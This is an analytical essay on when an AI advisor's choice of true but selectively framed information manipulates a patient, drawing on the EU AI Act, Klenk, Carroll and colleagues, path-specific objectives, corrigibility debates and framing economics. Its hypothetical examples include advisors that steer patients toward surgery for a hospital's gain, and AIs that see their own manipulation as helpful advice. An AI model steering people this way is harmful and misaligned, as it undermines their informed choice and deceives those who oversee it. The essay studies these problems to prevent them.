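Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

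The Act does not define "manipulative", but its preamble describes techniques that people are unaware of and others they are aware of but cannot control or resist. Legislators thus drew on both hidden influence and damage to a person's reasoning, and did not require the influence to be hidden.

Ana would probably have no case under this rule. The advisor's figures change her decision, but it would be hard to argue that a true survival figure appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed one. If both treatments are reasonable for her, significant harm is also unlikely. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks the law may miss more serious cases too. For example, a therapy chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts it will prevent this kind.

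Developers' rules can be stricter, because they don't require proof of harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, draws on all three criteria. Under it, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Breakey's sunlight test, and it could rule out some choices among sound arguments. For example, an advisor might be willing to tell Ana that it chose an argument because it was the clearest, but less willing to tell her that it chose the argument because it would get her to have the operation.

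OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* names more of the methods at issue in Ana's case. It lists selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints, concealing relevant facts and psychological manipulation as ways an assistant might steer a user. OpenAI prohibits these methods when the assistant uses them to pursue an agenda of its own, so an advisor that gave Ana only survival figures in order to fill the hospital's operating theatres would break the rule, even though the figures were true. To enforce the rule, OpenAI would have to find out why the advisor chose those figures, which it could not learn from the message or from Ana's response.

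## Criteria that judge why the advisor chose its message

Two advisors may both send Ana survival figures and predict that she will choose surgery. One sends everyone these figures as its standard text, while the other chooses messages to fill the hospital's operating theatres. Only the second would have sent her something else if the figures would have led her to choose radiation.

Perhaps the advisor may know which treatment Ana will choose after each message, as long as that knowledge doesn't affect which message it sends her. This rule would explain why she could complain about one of these advisors and not the other, even though both send her the same words with the same result.

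A third advisor makes the rule harder to accept. Ana has told it that she wants the tumour out, and it sends the survival figures because it predicts they will get her to choose surgery. It would also have sent something else if she had reacted differently, so it fails the rule, as the hospital's advisor does. That may seem harsh, since it is trying to get her what she wants, but it could have talked to her about her wish instead of choosing figures for their effect on her.

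### The indifference criterion

Klenk's *indifference criterion* counts an influence as manipulative if the influencer aims at some effect and did not choose the method in order to show the person reasons. For example, a fraudster texts a parent, posing as their child in distress. For Klenk, this is manipulative because the fraudster wants the money and would use any method that worked, whereas an account based on trickery would cite the plan to deceive the parent.

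The criterion can also apply to a system that has no intentions. A video site's suggestion of what to watch next may have the function of keeping people watching. If showing them reasons isn't part of that function, Klenk counts the suggestion as manipulation.

By this criterion, the hospital's advisor manipulates Ana even though its figures are true. Whether the standard text is manipulative depends on why the clinic adopted it. If the clinic tried several versions and kept the one that patients understood best, the text is not manipulative. If it kept the one that led to the most operations, the text is manipulative, even though the advisor uses no forecast about Ana. Asking what the advisor would have sent if Ana had reacted differently would miss this, because the clinic chose the text before she arrived.

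The third advisor fails the test if it picks the survival figures only because they will lead Ana to choose surgery. It could pass by reminding her that she wanted the tumour out and explaining that surgery removes it while radiation treats it in place. It might be just as sure that this would lead her to surgery, but it would have shown her a reason to choose it.

To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what a system sends with what it would have sent if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For Ana, that message would presumably contain both figures, so an advisor that sends only one looks suspicious, but a strict word limit could also explain the omission. A match doesn't prove much either, because the most informative message might happen to lead her to surgery, and the hospital's advisor would then send it anyway. The comparison would work better over many patients, since that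 advisor would depart from the most informative message mainly when that message would lead to radiation.

The wording alone can't replace this comparison. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or an innocent remark.

Klenk admits that the criterion needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons requires. He also worries that it might count all generative AI as manipulative, because a system that only predicts likely text is indifferent to truth and reasons. This second worry seems less serious for advisors, because a developer can train an advisor to give informative answers, which makes informing people part of its function. A system that only predicts text, meanwhile, may not aim at any effect on people.

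### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. It has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

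Incentives and intent both help explain why an advisor chose its message, but an advisor can have an incentive to steer someone without intending to. If the hospital rewards its advisor for every operation, the advisor has an incentive to send Ana the survival figures. But with too little training, it may never learn that the figures affect her decision. It might also send them once while trying out messages at random. Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation that included such accidents would be too broad, which is a reason to make intent part of the definition.

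Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in an AI system. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss requires that the system could have acted differently and that no other action was better according to its goals and model of the world. This definition is hard to apply to language models because researchers can't directly observe their goals or world models.

Another approach is to check whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Researchers could simulate Ana, reverse her reactions to the two kinds of figures, and see whether the advisor switches messages. They would have to make sure the advisor had learned the new reactions, since it might keep sending the old message if it still predicted the old ones.

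An incentive can arise without anyone planning it. Suppose the developer trains the advisor on patients' ratings, and patients who choose surgery tend to give higher ratings than those facing weeks of radiation. The advisor then has an incentive to lead people to surgery, although nobody mentioned surgery in its instructions. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole training setup as well as the stated objective. They add that a system optimising over a longer period has more opportunities to manipulate.

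They also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. People who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, they say, and those who know but don't assent are being coerced. This is hard to reconcile with Klenk's example of the tedious cancellation page, since customers who give up haven't assented to anything, but calling them coerced seems too strong. Harm is difficult for a different reason, which is that saying an advisor made Ana worse off requires a baseline, and choosing one involves a judgement about what is good for her.

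Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of a system that picks the order of maths exercises to help students learn more. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on it. A student can also ask for this kind of influence. A workable rule therefore has to specify which effects an advisor may aim for.

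### When the aim is to help

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it follows its overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them" (Carey and Everitt 2023, *Human Control*). What this requires depends on which kinds of influence count as inappropriate. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about this in 2018, in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's essay about the billionaire and his valet.

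Christiano wanted to ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. He recognised that it could lie, but thought that further questions would then force it to tell increasingly elaborate lies. In his view, an AI would therefore either behave well or be engaged in sophisticated deception, with no unclear cases in between.

Wei Dai's counterexample falls between the two. An AI tells its user that they should probably adopt a certain moral view and offers to lay out the main arguments on both sides. It is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to some types of argument. It also makes the arguments easy to follow, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The user asks plenty of questions, gets honest answers, and ends up with a mistaken view.

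Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want and did not expect to rule out moral error. Wei Dai replied that people often have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop. In that case, the result depends largely on what the AI tends to do.

The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose an advisor has no preference about which treatment she has but thinks survival matters more than the weeks of recovery. It explains survival first and at greater length, as it would have however she was going to react, and she chooses surgery. The advisor's view of what matters has decided her treatment without targeted selection, so banning targeted selection would not prevent this kind of influence.

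A helpful aim can also produce targeted selection. If the developer's only instruction is to give Ana the best chance of being alive in five years, an advisor that believes surgery is slightly safer will look for the message that gets her to choose surgery. The instruction doesn't favour surgery or mention her choice, but changing her choice is a way to carry it out.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, judged such cases by the AI's motive. He thought the AI would have an ulterior motive if it got the billionaire to focus on charities' administrative costs because this made the charities easier for it to evaluate, but he saw no problem if it did so because it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal. Ideally, the AI would also tell the billionaire which approaches it expects could convince him and ask which he would endorse. Ana's advisor could likewise use its forecast to warn her that her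 choice may depend on which figures she sees, and ask how she wants to see them.

### Fixed formats

The simplest way to prevent targeted selection is to fix the advisor's message in advance. A hospital could require it to present the same facts in the same order to every patient. If the format contains only survival figures, Ana will choose surgery. The advisor may predict this, but its prediction can't change what she reads.

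A fixed format greatly reduces the advisor's control over the hundred patients in the earlier example, because the advisor can no longer match its message to each patient.

But somebody still has to set the format. In that example, changing it would affect which patients have surgery but not how many. In other groups, such as the doctors in the framing experiment, it would also change the total, so a hospital could pick the format that filled its operating theatres. The hospital would then be making the targeted selection once, for everyone, before any patient asked for advice. A public body with no stake in the treatments could set the format instead, but it would still have to decide what to put first.

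A fixed format is also less helpful. If Ana doesn't understand the figures, the advisor can't try another explanation. The hospital could add prepared answers to common questions, but the more freely the advisor can choose among them, the more room it has for targeted selection.

### Random choice

The advisor could instead draw its message at random from a set of acceptable ones. Two of the original four messages lead Ana to surgery and two to radiation, so if all four are equally likely, she has a 50 percent chance of choosing surgery. Adding silence as a fifth, equally likely option raises this to 60 percent, because the brochure also leads her to surgery.

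The odds therefore depend on how the developer draws up the list. If the developer accepts ten versions of the survival message and only two of the mortality message, Ana's chance of choosing surgery rises to 83 percent. The developer could give each kind of figure, survival or mortality, the same chance regardless of how many versions it has. But the developer would then have to decide which differences between messages matter, and giving each kind an equal chance is itself a choice of odds.

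Ivanković and Moles doubt that randomising is practical or desirable in many cases. They cite the argument that a doctor can hardly randomise the framing once a patient has asked for help. They also point out that if the choice is truly random, nobody can veto a harmful arrangement, such as prominently displaying iron-rich food that would injure some customers. If a manager removes the harmful layouts first, she is already interfering. They ask why she shouldn't then remove the layouts that benefit nobody too, and question whether drawing lots among the rest eliminates choice architecture.

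The practical objection is weaker for software, which can easily draw a frame at random. The point about vetoes is stronger, but it doesn't show that every veto amounts to targeted selection. A developer can remove false or confusing messages without knowing which treatment they lead to. If an operation would be especially dangerous for Ana because of a heart condition, the developer can require every acceptable message to say so. This protects her by informing her, without picking the message by the treatment she will choose.

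The lottery is harder to justify to Ana. Nobody chose surgery for her, but she might be appalled to learn that a random number had determined her treatment. Once the advisor has drawn a message, it also knows what she will choose, and it could draw again. A lottery seems most defensible when the remaining messages are equally informative, because the advisor then has no better reason to prefer one of them.

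### Leaving the choice out of the score

An advisor could write several drafts and send the one with the best score for accuracy, relevance and clarity. The score would not depend on which treatment each draft would lead Ana to choose. Unlike a fixed format, this would let the advisor adapt its explanation to her.

But omitting her choice from the score may not be enough. If the advisor estimates clarity from patients' ratings, and patients who choose surgery give higher ratings, her choice still affects the score indirectly. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove such indirect incentives.

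Their method uses a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what affects what. One type of node stands for the system's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for other relevant facts. Arrows show direct effects. A simple diagram for Ana has these arrows:

- message → understanding → reward
- message → choice → reward
- understanding → choice

A system can have an incentive to control something if the arrows lead from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Here the advisor can have an incentive to control both Ana's understanding and her choice.

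Farquhar and colleagues call a state *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to specify what the system should aim for in it. People's political beliefs may be an example. The system's actions can still affect the delicate state, but the designer calculates the system's reward as if that state were what it would have been after some default action. The system then gains no reward by changing that state.

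Let u(m) be Ana's understanding after message m, let c(m) again be the treatment she chooses, and let m₀ be the default message. An ordinary advisor picks m to maximise the reward R(u(m), c(m)). If we treat Ana's choice as delicate, an advisor with the path-specific objective maximises R(u(m), c(m₀)) instead. The message can still affect the reward through her understanding, but the objective holds her choice fixed at what it would have been after the default message.

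For example, suppose the hospital's advisor gets up to 10 points for clarity and 5 more if Ana has surgery. The default is silence, after which the brochure leads her to surgery. The numbers are invented:

| Message | Clarity | Ana chooses | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival figures | 7 | Surgery | 12 | 12 |
| Mortality figures | 8 | Radiation | 8 | 13 |

The ordinary advisor sends the survival figures to get the bonus. Under the path-specific objective, the advisor gets the bonus for either message, so it sends the clearer one, and Ana chooses radiation. The advisor may have predicted her choice, but the prediction did not affect which message it sent.

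Here the designer could delete the bonus. The default matters more when the value of a message depends on Ana's choice. Suppose the reward is how useful she finds the advice a month later, and the advisor has two drafts. One describes recovery from surgery and the other describes weeks of radiation sessions. If the default leads to surgery, the advisor will score both drafts as if Ana were going to have surgery, so it will prefer the first. Reading that draft might make surgery more attractive to her. If the default led to radiation, the advisor would prefer the second draft. So whoever sets the default can still influence her treatment.

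Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the value of the delicate state. The designer could simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, such as giving Ana the clinic's standard leaflet, or estimate how the state usually changes, for example how patients' preferences develop between diagnosis and treatment. The crudest method is to fix the state at its current value, which in Ana's case is the treatment she favours when she asks. Carroll and colleagues object that these choices involve hidden value judgements, as does deciding which parts of a person count as delicate.

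### Side effects of an advisor with no such aim

In a simple example of the method, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated the reward as if the person were still on the path, the agent took the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, an advisor could help Ana prepare for surgery once she has chosen it, without having had a reason to make her choose it.

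They also tested the method on simulated content recommenders that were rewarded when users clicked on an article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating their preferences as delicate reduced the change in those preferences but did not eliminate it, and the recommenders' accuracy did not fall meaningfully. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed users the same topics more often.

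Farquhar and colleagues assumed that showing people a topic increases their interest in it, so the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real advisors influence people. It does show that people's preferences can still change when the advisor has no incentive to change them. The method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they say stability is hard to prove.

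A change of wording can reverse Ana's choice. Suppose surgery is easier to explain than radiation, so the clearest message usually makes surgery sound simpler. An advisor optimized only for clarity would then lead many patients to surgery without any incentive to do so. If both treatments are reasonable, this may do little harm to any one patient. But a hospital should still want to know about it, and wouldn't find it by checking the advisor's objective.

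The method is also hard to use outside a simulation. Except for effects within a single step, experiments alone can't identify the quantities it requires, so the designer needs further assumptions. The designer must also decide which facts belong in the diagram and observe them at least partly, which is hard when they are mental states. Ana's understanding and her choice may be harder to separate in her mind than in the diagram.

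### Caring whether the person understands

Byrnes (2026) bases an objection on this difficulty in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks the proposal that an AI should give people relevant information without optimising for what they end up wanting fits our intuitions well, but would make the AI a bad explainer. To explain something new and unintuitive, the AI has to notice where people are confused and plan how to correct the confusion. It therefore has to optimise for what they believe, and people's beliefs are closely linked to their desires.

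The objection succeeds against a ban on aiming at any effect on people, which would rule out the maths exercises, but it is less successful against a ban on aiming at a particular choice. Suppose an advisor wants Ana to be able to say correctly how many patients survive each treatment, how long recovery takes and what the side effects are. It rejects drafts that would confuse her and keeps trying until she understands. If two drafts teach her equally well but lead to different treatments, it picks one at random. If one teaches her better, it sends that one and accepts whichever treatment she then chooses.

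This advisor can also give effective warnings. If a patient is about to take two drugs that react badly together, it will keep explaining until she understands the danger, and almost anyone who understands it will avoid the combination. It behaves differently from an advisor that aims at her choice only if she understands the danger and still wants both drugs. In that case, it stops looking for words that would change her mind.

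To avoid steering a patient, the advisor would have to give equal weight to correcting all her misunderstandings. If it corrected her exaggerated fears about surgery but not those about radiation, it would improve her understanding while pushing her towards surgery. It would also need a list of what she ought to understand, and Wei Dai's example shows how a biased list could mislead her even if the advisor had no ulterior motive.

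The distinction between aiming at a person's understanding and aiming at her choice is least useful when she needs to understand what to do. If the advisor's goal is for Ana to "understand" that surgery is best for her, the two aims are almost the same. This is close to the case that most concerns Byrnes, who wants advanced AI to explain important truths about AI safety and strategy. Someone who becomes convinced that only one plan can work has little left to decide. Ana has more left to decide, because she can know all the facts about both treatments and still have to weigh survival against side effects.

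### Whether better prediction makes the distinction meaningless

Byrnes's other objection is that the better someone can model a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether they are manipulating that person. He thinks our idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the result back to Bob's will, not yours. This treats each person's will as a starting point with no causes of its own. But he argues that people's deepest desires depend on their biology and surroundings, and that a good enough predictor would see this and regard a person as one more system that responds predictably to interventions.

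But a choice can be predictable and still be one's own. Loving parents will almost certainly refuse an offer of money for their child, and the refusal is still theirs. Ben's choice is also completely predictable, yet he will choose surgery whatever the advisor sends. Ana's choice raises doubts because it depends on how the advisor words the results.

Better prediction makes it easier to detect what Ana is responding to. A good model of her could show whether her choice would change if the survival rate changed, and whether it would change if only the description of that rate changed. Dependence on the rate suggests that she is responding to reasons, while dependence on the description suggests that something else is affecting her. This at least partly distinguishes advice from manipulation without assuming that her will has no causes.

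This distinction is incomplete. Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes him into deeply wanting to produce paperclips, so he makes clever plans to produce them. His choices might respond well to facts about paperclips even though the AI gave him the goal. To explain what went wrong, we would have to consider how he came to have that desire, or what he wanted before.

Byrnes also has a practical worry that doesn't depend on free will. People who learn to influence others rarely think of themselves as manipulators, and instead call what they do inspiration or leadership. He fears that an AI with a goal of its own and a general desire not to manipulate people would likewise think of its manipulation as helpful advice.

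A path-specific objective is less open to this kind of self-deception because the designer fixes what counts toward the reward instead of relying on the advisor's own idea of manipulation. But the designer's categories may not match the advisor's. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system may not represent a person's beliefs and preferences separately, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone's mind even when it has that effect.

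## Criteria that compare the choice with what the person wants

Perhaps the advisor's reasons matter less than whether Ana ends up with the treatment she wants. To judge that, we need a baseline for what she wants that doesn't depend on what the advisor got her to choose. It could be what she would have wanted without the advisor, what she would conclude after ideal reflection, or what she would choose no matter how the options were presented.

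### The person without the AI

In 2024 Max Harms, who works on corrigible AI, suggested comparing a person's values after an AI acts with the values they would have had if it had done nothing. Harms's formula multiplies the power the AI gives the person by the similarity between the two sets of values, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they don't overlap. An action that doubled that power but halved the similarity would get the same score. Harms has since withdrawn the formula because of a separate mistake in how it measured power, but the comparison of values could still serve as a baseline.

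Harms meant the comparison only as a stopgap. It penalises good counsel along with manipulation, and Harms admitted that it could discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argued that the problem was worse, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the stopgap should protect people's terminal values (what they want for its own sake), not their plans. Under this rule, an AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which would change their plan but not what they value. It should not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs.

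Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection. But the stories about pigs may also be true, and someone deciding whether to give up meat might want to hear them. Armstrong's billionaire asked his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. He wanted help forming his values, and the stopgap would penalise the valet for giving it.

The stopgap also does little to protect Ana. She presumably wants to live and avoid suffering just as much whether she reads survival or mortality figures, so her terminal values stay the same and no penalty applies. The hospital's advisor could send her whichever figures brought it more surgery patients. We could compare her choices instead of her values. Without the advisor, she would read the brochure and choose surgery, so any message that led her to choose radiation would count against the advisor, even if it corrected a mistake in the brochure.

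Another difficulty is that other people may influence Ana while the AI does nothing. If a salesman would otherwise change what she cares about, an AI that protects her from him moves her values away from the baseline. Harms suggested comparing values only over the next moment, so that the baseline is roughly what the person values now. This handles the salesman case, but it still doesn't affect which figures Ana sees.

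### The person after ideal reflection

Byrnes also considers using as a baseline what people would eventually conclude, given infinite time and good conditions for thinking. An AI would be counselling someone if it pushed them towards those conclusions, and manipulating them if it pushed them away. On this view, an advisor can tell Ana true things that change her mind, provided they move her towards what she would eventually conclude.

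This baseline would not make the advisor neutral. If ideal reflection would lead Ana to surgery, an advisor that searches for the message most likely to get her to choose surgery is counselling her, but it is still engaged in targeted selection. So the baseline could at best define good steering, and only if there is exactly one ideal conclusion and the advisor can find it out.

Byrnes doubts there is a well-defined answer to what a person would want given literally infinite time to think. He wonders whether the person would go mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. A commenter on his essay thinks people have contradictory desires that don't extrapolate to anything coherent.

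A month, a second opinion and some conversations with former patients might be enough for Ana to choose a treatment. But even if she reflected carefully, her conclusion might depend on which patient she met first. If she first met someone who had recovered easily from surgery, she might ask the others different questions than if she had first met someone who was happy with radiation.

Another commenter describes a way to deal with this, based on a proposal by the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The AI would consider the many people you could become and act only in ways they would approve of on the whole. Suppose it can give you a series of experiences, each of which makes you care more about either cats or dogs. Each experience has half the effect of the one before. If cats and dogs are equally likely at every step, your possible future selves are spread evenly between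 two extremes, equally far from your current preference. Their average preference is the same as yours now, so the AI has little room to push you either way.

But suppose one experience would move you a full unit towards cats and nothing would move you towards dogs. If futures with and without that experience count equally, the average moves half a unit towards cats. Somebody has to choose the weights, and they could give the experience less weight because it is contrived, or more because the AI would have to go to great lengths to shield you from it. Another commenter suggests that your values should determine which futures count, but the averaging was supposed to find your values.

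Even if there were a unique conclusion, Ana could not check the advisor's forecast of it, because she will never complete the reflection. Current models are poor at predicting how individuals will answer ordinary questions, so there is little reason to trust their forecasts of answers that nobody will ever give. An advisor that put its forecast above her stated wishes would also be hard to correct, since it could dismiss her objections as insufficiently reflective. Byrnes similarly worries that such an AI would not be corrigible.

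A more modest version relies on Ana's own view of which changes of mind to trust. One commenter bases it on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally defer to their own future opinions. There are exceptions, such as opinions they will form when drunk. Many people also refuse to try heroin, although they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their desires as legitimate.

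People have to make this judgement beforehand because, as Byrnes notes, someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be happy about it. For the same reason, Ana being glad of her treatment a year later would prove little, since she might have been equally glad of the other one. But she could say in advance that she would trust a decision she made after seeing both figures and talking to a nurse, and would distrust one she made in a panic at night. The advisor could then help her decide in the way she trusts without aiming at either treatment. This seems the most useful form of the reflection baseline, though it won't settle the matter if she trusts two ways of deciding that lead to different treatments.

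### Choices that survive every presentation

Some economists look only at what people choose and avoid speculating about reflection. In 2008, Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein proposed treating a person's choice as a function, c(A, f), of a set of options, A, and a *frame*, f, a feature of the situation that has no bearing on how good the options are. For Ana, A contains surgery and radiation, and the advisor's alternative wordings are frames.

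In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel used this idea to define preference in a way that allows for inconsistent choices. A person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never pick the other when both are available, whatever the frame. Ben unambiguously chooses surgery over radiation. Ana doesn't unambiguously choose either over the other. But if she would never pick regular scans when she could have surgery or radiation, both treatments rank above scans. By this standard, an advisor that got her to choose scans by lying would have led her to something she doesn't want. The standard doesn't determine which of the two treatments the advisor should lead her to.

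It also leaves open which differences count as frames. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of someone who picks ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The season isn't a frame, because it changes which one the person prefers. Telling Ana that her heart condition makes surgery dangerous isn't a frame either. A pre-ticked box is harder to classify. Goldin and Reck treat pension defaults as frames partly because workers in the firm they studied did not seem to take the default as advice. Ana might well take her advisor's default as advice, which would give her a reason to choose that option.

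### A pension example

Bernheim and Rangel's definition is hard to apply because researchers usually see each person choose under only one frame. Goldin and Reck worked out how to learn something about people's preferences anyway. Suppose 30 percent of workers join a pension plan when they have to sign up, and 80 percent when they have to opt out. If nobody does the opposite of the default just because it is the default, there are three groups:

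| Group | When they must sign up | When they must opt out | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrol | Enrolled | Enrolled | 30% |
| Never enrol | Not enrolled | Not enrolled | 20% |
| Follow the default | Not enrolled | Enrolled | 50% |

Half of the workers are consistent, meaning that they would make the same choice under either rule. Let Y₀ be the share who enrol when they must sign up and Y₁ the share who enrol when they must opt out. The share of consistent workers who prefer to enrol is then:

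Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60 percent

This calculation requires four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't change which option people prefer.
2. The workers under the two rules are alike, as they would be if chance decided who got which rule.
3. People who make the same choice under both rules prefer what they choose.
4. The default only ever pulls people towards itself.

Assumption 3 fails if people make the same mistake under both rules. Some workers might always put immediate spending first, so they never enrol and regret it when they retire. Likewise, Ben could mistakenly choose surgery after every message because he has a false belief about radiation that none of the messages corrects.

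If assumption 4 fails, the figure of 60 percent is too low. Suppose 10 percent of workers defy the default, enrolling only when they must sign up. Another 20 percent always enrol, 10 percent never do and 60 percent follow the default. The enrolment totals are still 30 and 80 percent, but two thirds of the consistent workers prefer to enrol.

This assumption is much less plausible for an advisor's messages than for pension defaults. In the earlier example of a hundred patients, switching everyone from one message to the other moves as many patients toward surgery as away from it, so fifty choose surgery under either message. Goldin and Reck's formula would wrongly classify all hundred as consistent. Without assumption 4, we can't infer anything from these totals about how many patients prefer surgery.

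### The people who follow the default

Even if all four assumptions hold, the 60 percent applies only to the consistent workers. The other half of the workers might all want a pension but not get round to signing up, might all want the money now but not get round to opting out, or might have no preference. Each possibility fits the data, so the share of all workers who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

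Assigning defaults at random doesn't remove the problem. If a coin toss decided each worker's default, 55 percent would enrol, compared with 60 percent of the consistent workers. Goldin and Reck point out that randomising a frame pulls the result towards one half, and that this could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

They applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 percent under the old rule and 85.9 percent under the new one. By the same calculation, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enrol.

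How many of the remaining employees want to enrol depends on why they follow the default. If they have the same preferences as consistent colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 71 percent want to enrol. If people follow the default mainly because they have little to gain from choosing, the estimate is 56 percent. Without either assumption, the share could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

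Researchers could learn more by changing the conditions in which people choose. Some workers might follow the default when they are in a hurry but choose for themselves when they have time. If having more time doesn't change what they prefer, their unhurried choices show what they also wanted when they were in a hurry. Goldin and Reck use an invented example about sharing personal data to show that these people may differ greatly from everyone else. In the example, 53 percent of those who choose consistently even in a hurry agree to share their data, compared with 25 percent of those who choose consistently only when they have time. Researchers can't use this method to learn what people want if they follow the default however much time they have.

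### What individual forecasts add

A predictive advisor could identify every worker who follows the default and any who defy it, so it would not need to estimate the size of each group. Economists would find these forecasts very useful, since they normally see only one choice per person.

But the advisor would not be able to infer from its forecasts what a person who follows the default wants. It would predict that she will end up without a pension under one rule and with a pension under the other, and perfectly reliable forecasts would only make those two predictions more certain.

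The advisor could also forecast what Ana would choose after seeing both kinds of figures and thinking for a week. The forecast wouldn't show that this choice is her real preference, though there may be good reasons to give it extra weight. Goldin and Reck note that researchers can infer everyone's preferences from their choices under a frame if they know that everyone picks their best option under it, but that with defaults and the order of options there is often little reason to believe that any frame meets this condition.

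Information about people's lives can help when their choices depend on the default. In the firm that Goldin and Reck studied, workers had to stay for two years to keep the employer's contributions, and those likely to leave sooner were more likely to prefer not to enrol. An advisor that knew someone intended to move abroad in six months would have a reason to leave her out of the plan, even if she would accept either default. But it would be relying on her intention to move rather than on a choice she would make however the options were framed.

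### AI choice engines

Sunstein wants to use AI in roughly this way. In *Brave New World?* (2024), he describes *choice engines*, which recommend options based on what people say about themselves and what they want. A laptop buyer might say it must cost less than $1,200, weigh under three pounds and run for eight hours on a battery. The engine could list suitable models, rank them as good, better and best, or name only the best one for her.

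His main argument is that people differ. Calorie labels are supposed to help people who struggle with self-control, but they seem to have more effect on people who don't. Some people would pay to receive reports on their home energy use, while others would pay to avoid them. An intervention can therefore change average behaviour in the right direction and still make people worse off. An engine that could distinguish between these people could help those who need it and leave the rest alone.

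Calboli and Engelen similarly argue that AI could help identify people's preferences and match the type of nudge to each person's susceptibility. They add that governments can't simply copy what has worked for companies.

Sunstein also hopes that choice engines can correct *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. For example, a buyer might reject a car that costs $800 more but would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years. An engine could show her the savings, or make her click through several warnings before she buys the cheaper car. A highly paternalistic engine could forbid her from buying it, but Sunstein favours a high degree of freedom of choice. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity while helping them overcome biases and a lack of information. He accepts that the engines could be biased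 and that companies could use them to exploit customers, and he wants legal safeguards.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that even a well-meaning engine steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own, even when they can opt out. That is true, and an engine that arranges the options to produce a predicted choice engages in targeted selection. But this is a weak objection to Sunstein, who openly describes some choice engines as paternalistic and thinks steering people can be justified if it makes their lives go better and they can still refuse.

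The Institute's stronger objection is to the standard the engine steers by. According to its essay, Sunstein wants engines to lead people to what they would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". That requires separating a person's biases from their preferences, and the Institute argues that the engine will be what separates them. Like Koralus, the Institute distinguishes agency from autonomy. The engine may be very good at getting people what they want while gradually taking over deciding what they should want.

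This is less of a risk for the laptop buyer, because she sets the requirements for price, weight and battery life herself and can check whether the recommendation meets them. If the car buyer has miscalculated her fuel costs, the engine can correct her arithmetic without questioning her values. The case is harder if she understands the figures and still prefers to have the $800 now, because she may have a present bias or she may have a good use for the money.

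Suppose Ana leans towards radiation because she dreads the weeks of recovery after surgery. The engine will lead her to surgery if it treats her dread as present bias, and to radiation if it treats it as a preference. It can't learn which is right from her choices, because they change with its message. Nor can it find out by forecasting what she would think without the bias, because that assumes the dread is a bias. The engine could ask her how much the recovery should count. Her answer would be a better guide than the engine's theory of her, although it may depend on how the engine words the question.

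## Whether disclosure removes the influence

The advisor could tell Ana how it may be influencing her and let her correct for it, instead of working out what she really wants. It could say that its wording may affect her choice, or admit the purpose of the wording, for example that it gave her survival figures to get her to choose surgery. It could disclose that it thinks surgery is better for her, or that the hospital earns more from operations. It could also tell her its prediction, such as a 70 percent chance that she will choose surgery.

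Ana can learn one of these things without learning the rest. If she learns that the hospital profits from operations, she still doesn't know that she would have chosen radiation if she had been shown mortality figures. An advisor that sends everyone the same standard text has no hidden purpose to disclose, but it can still predict her choice. Pradhan and colleagues found that current models often don't disclose even their own opinions.

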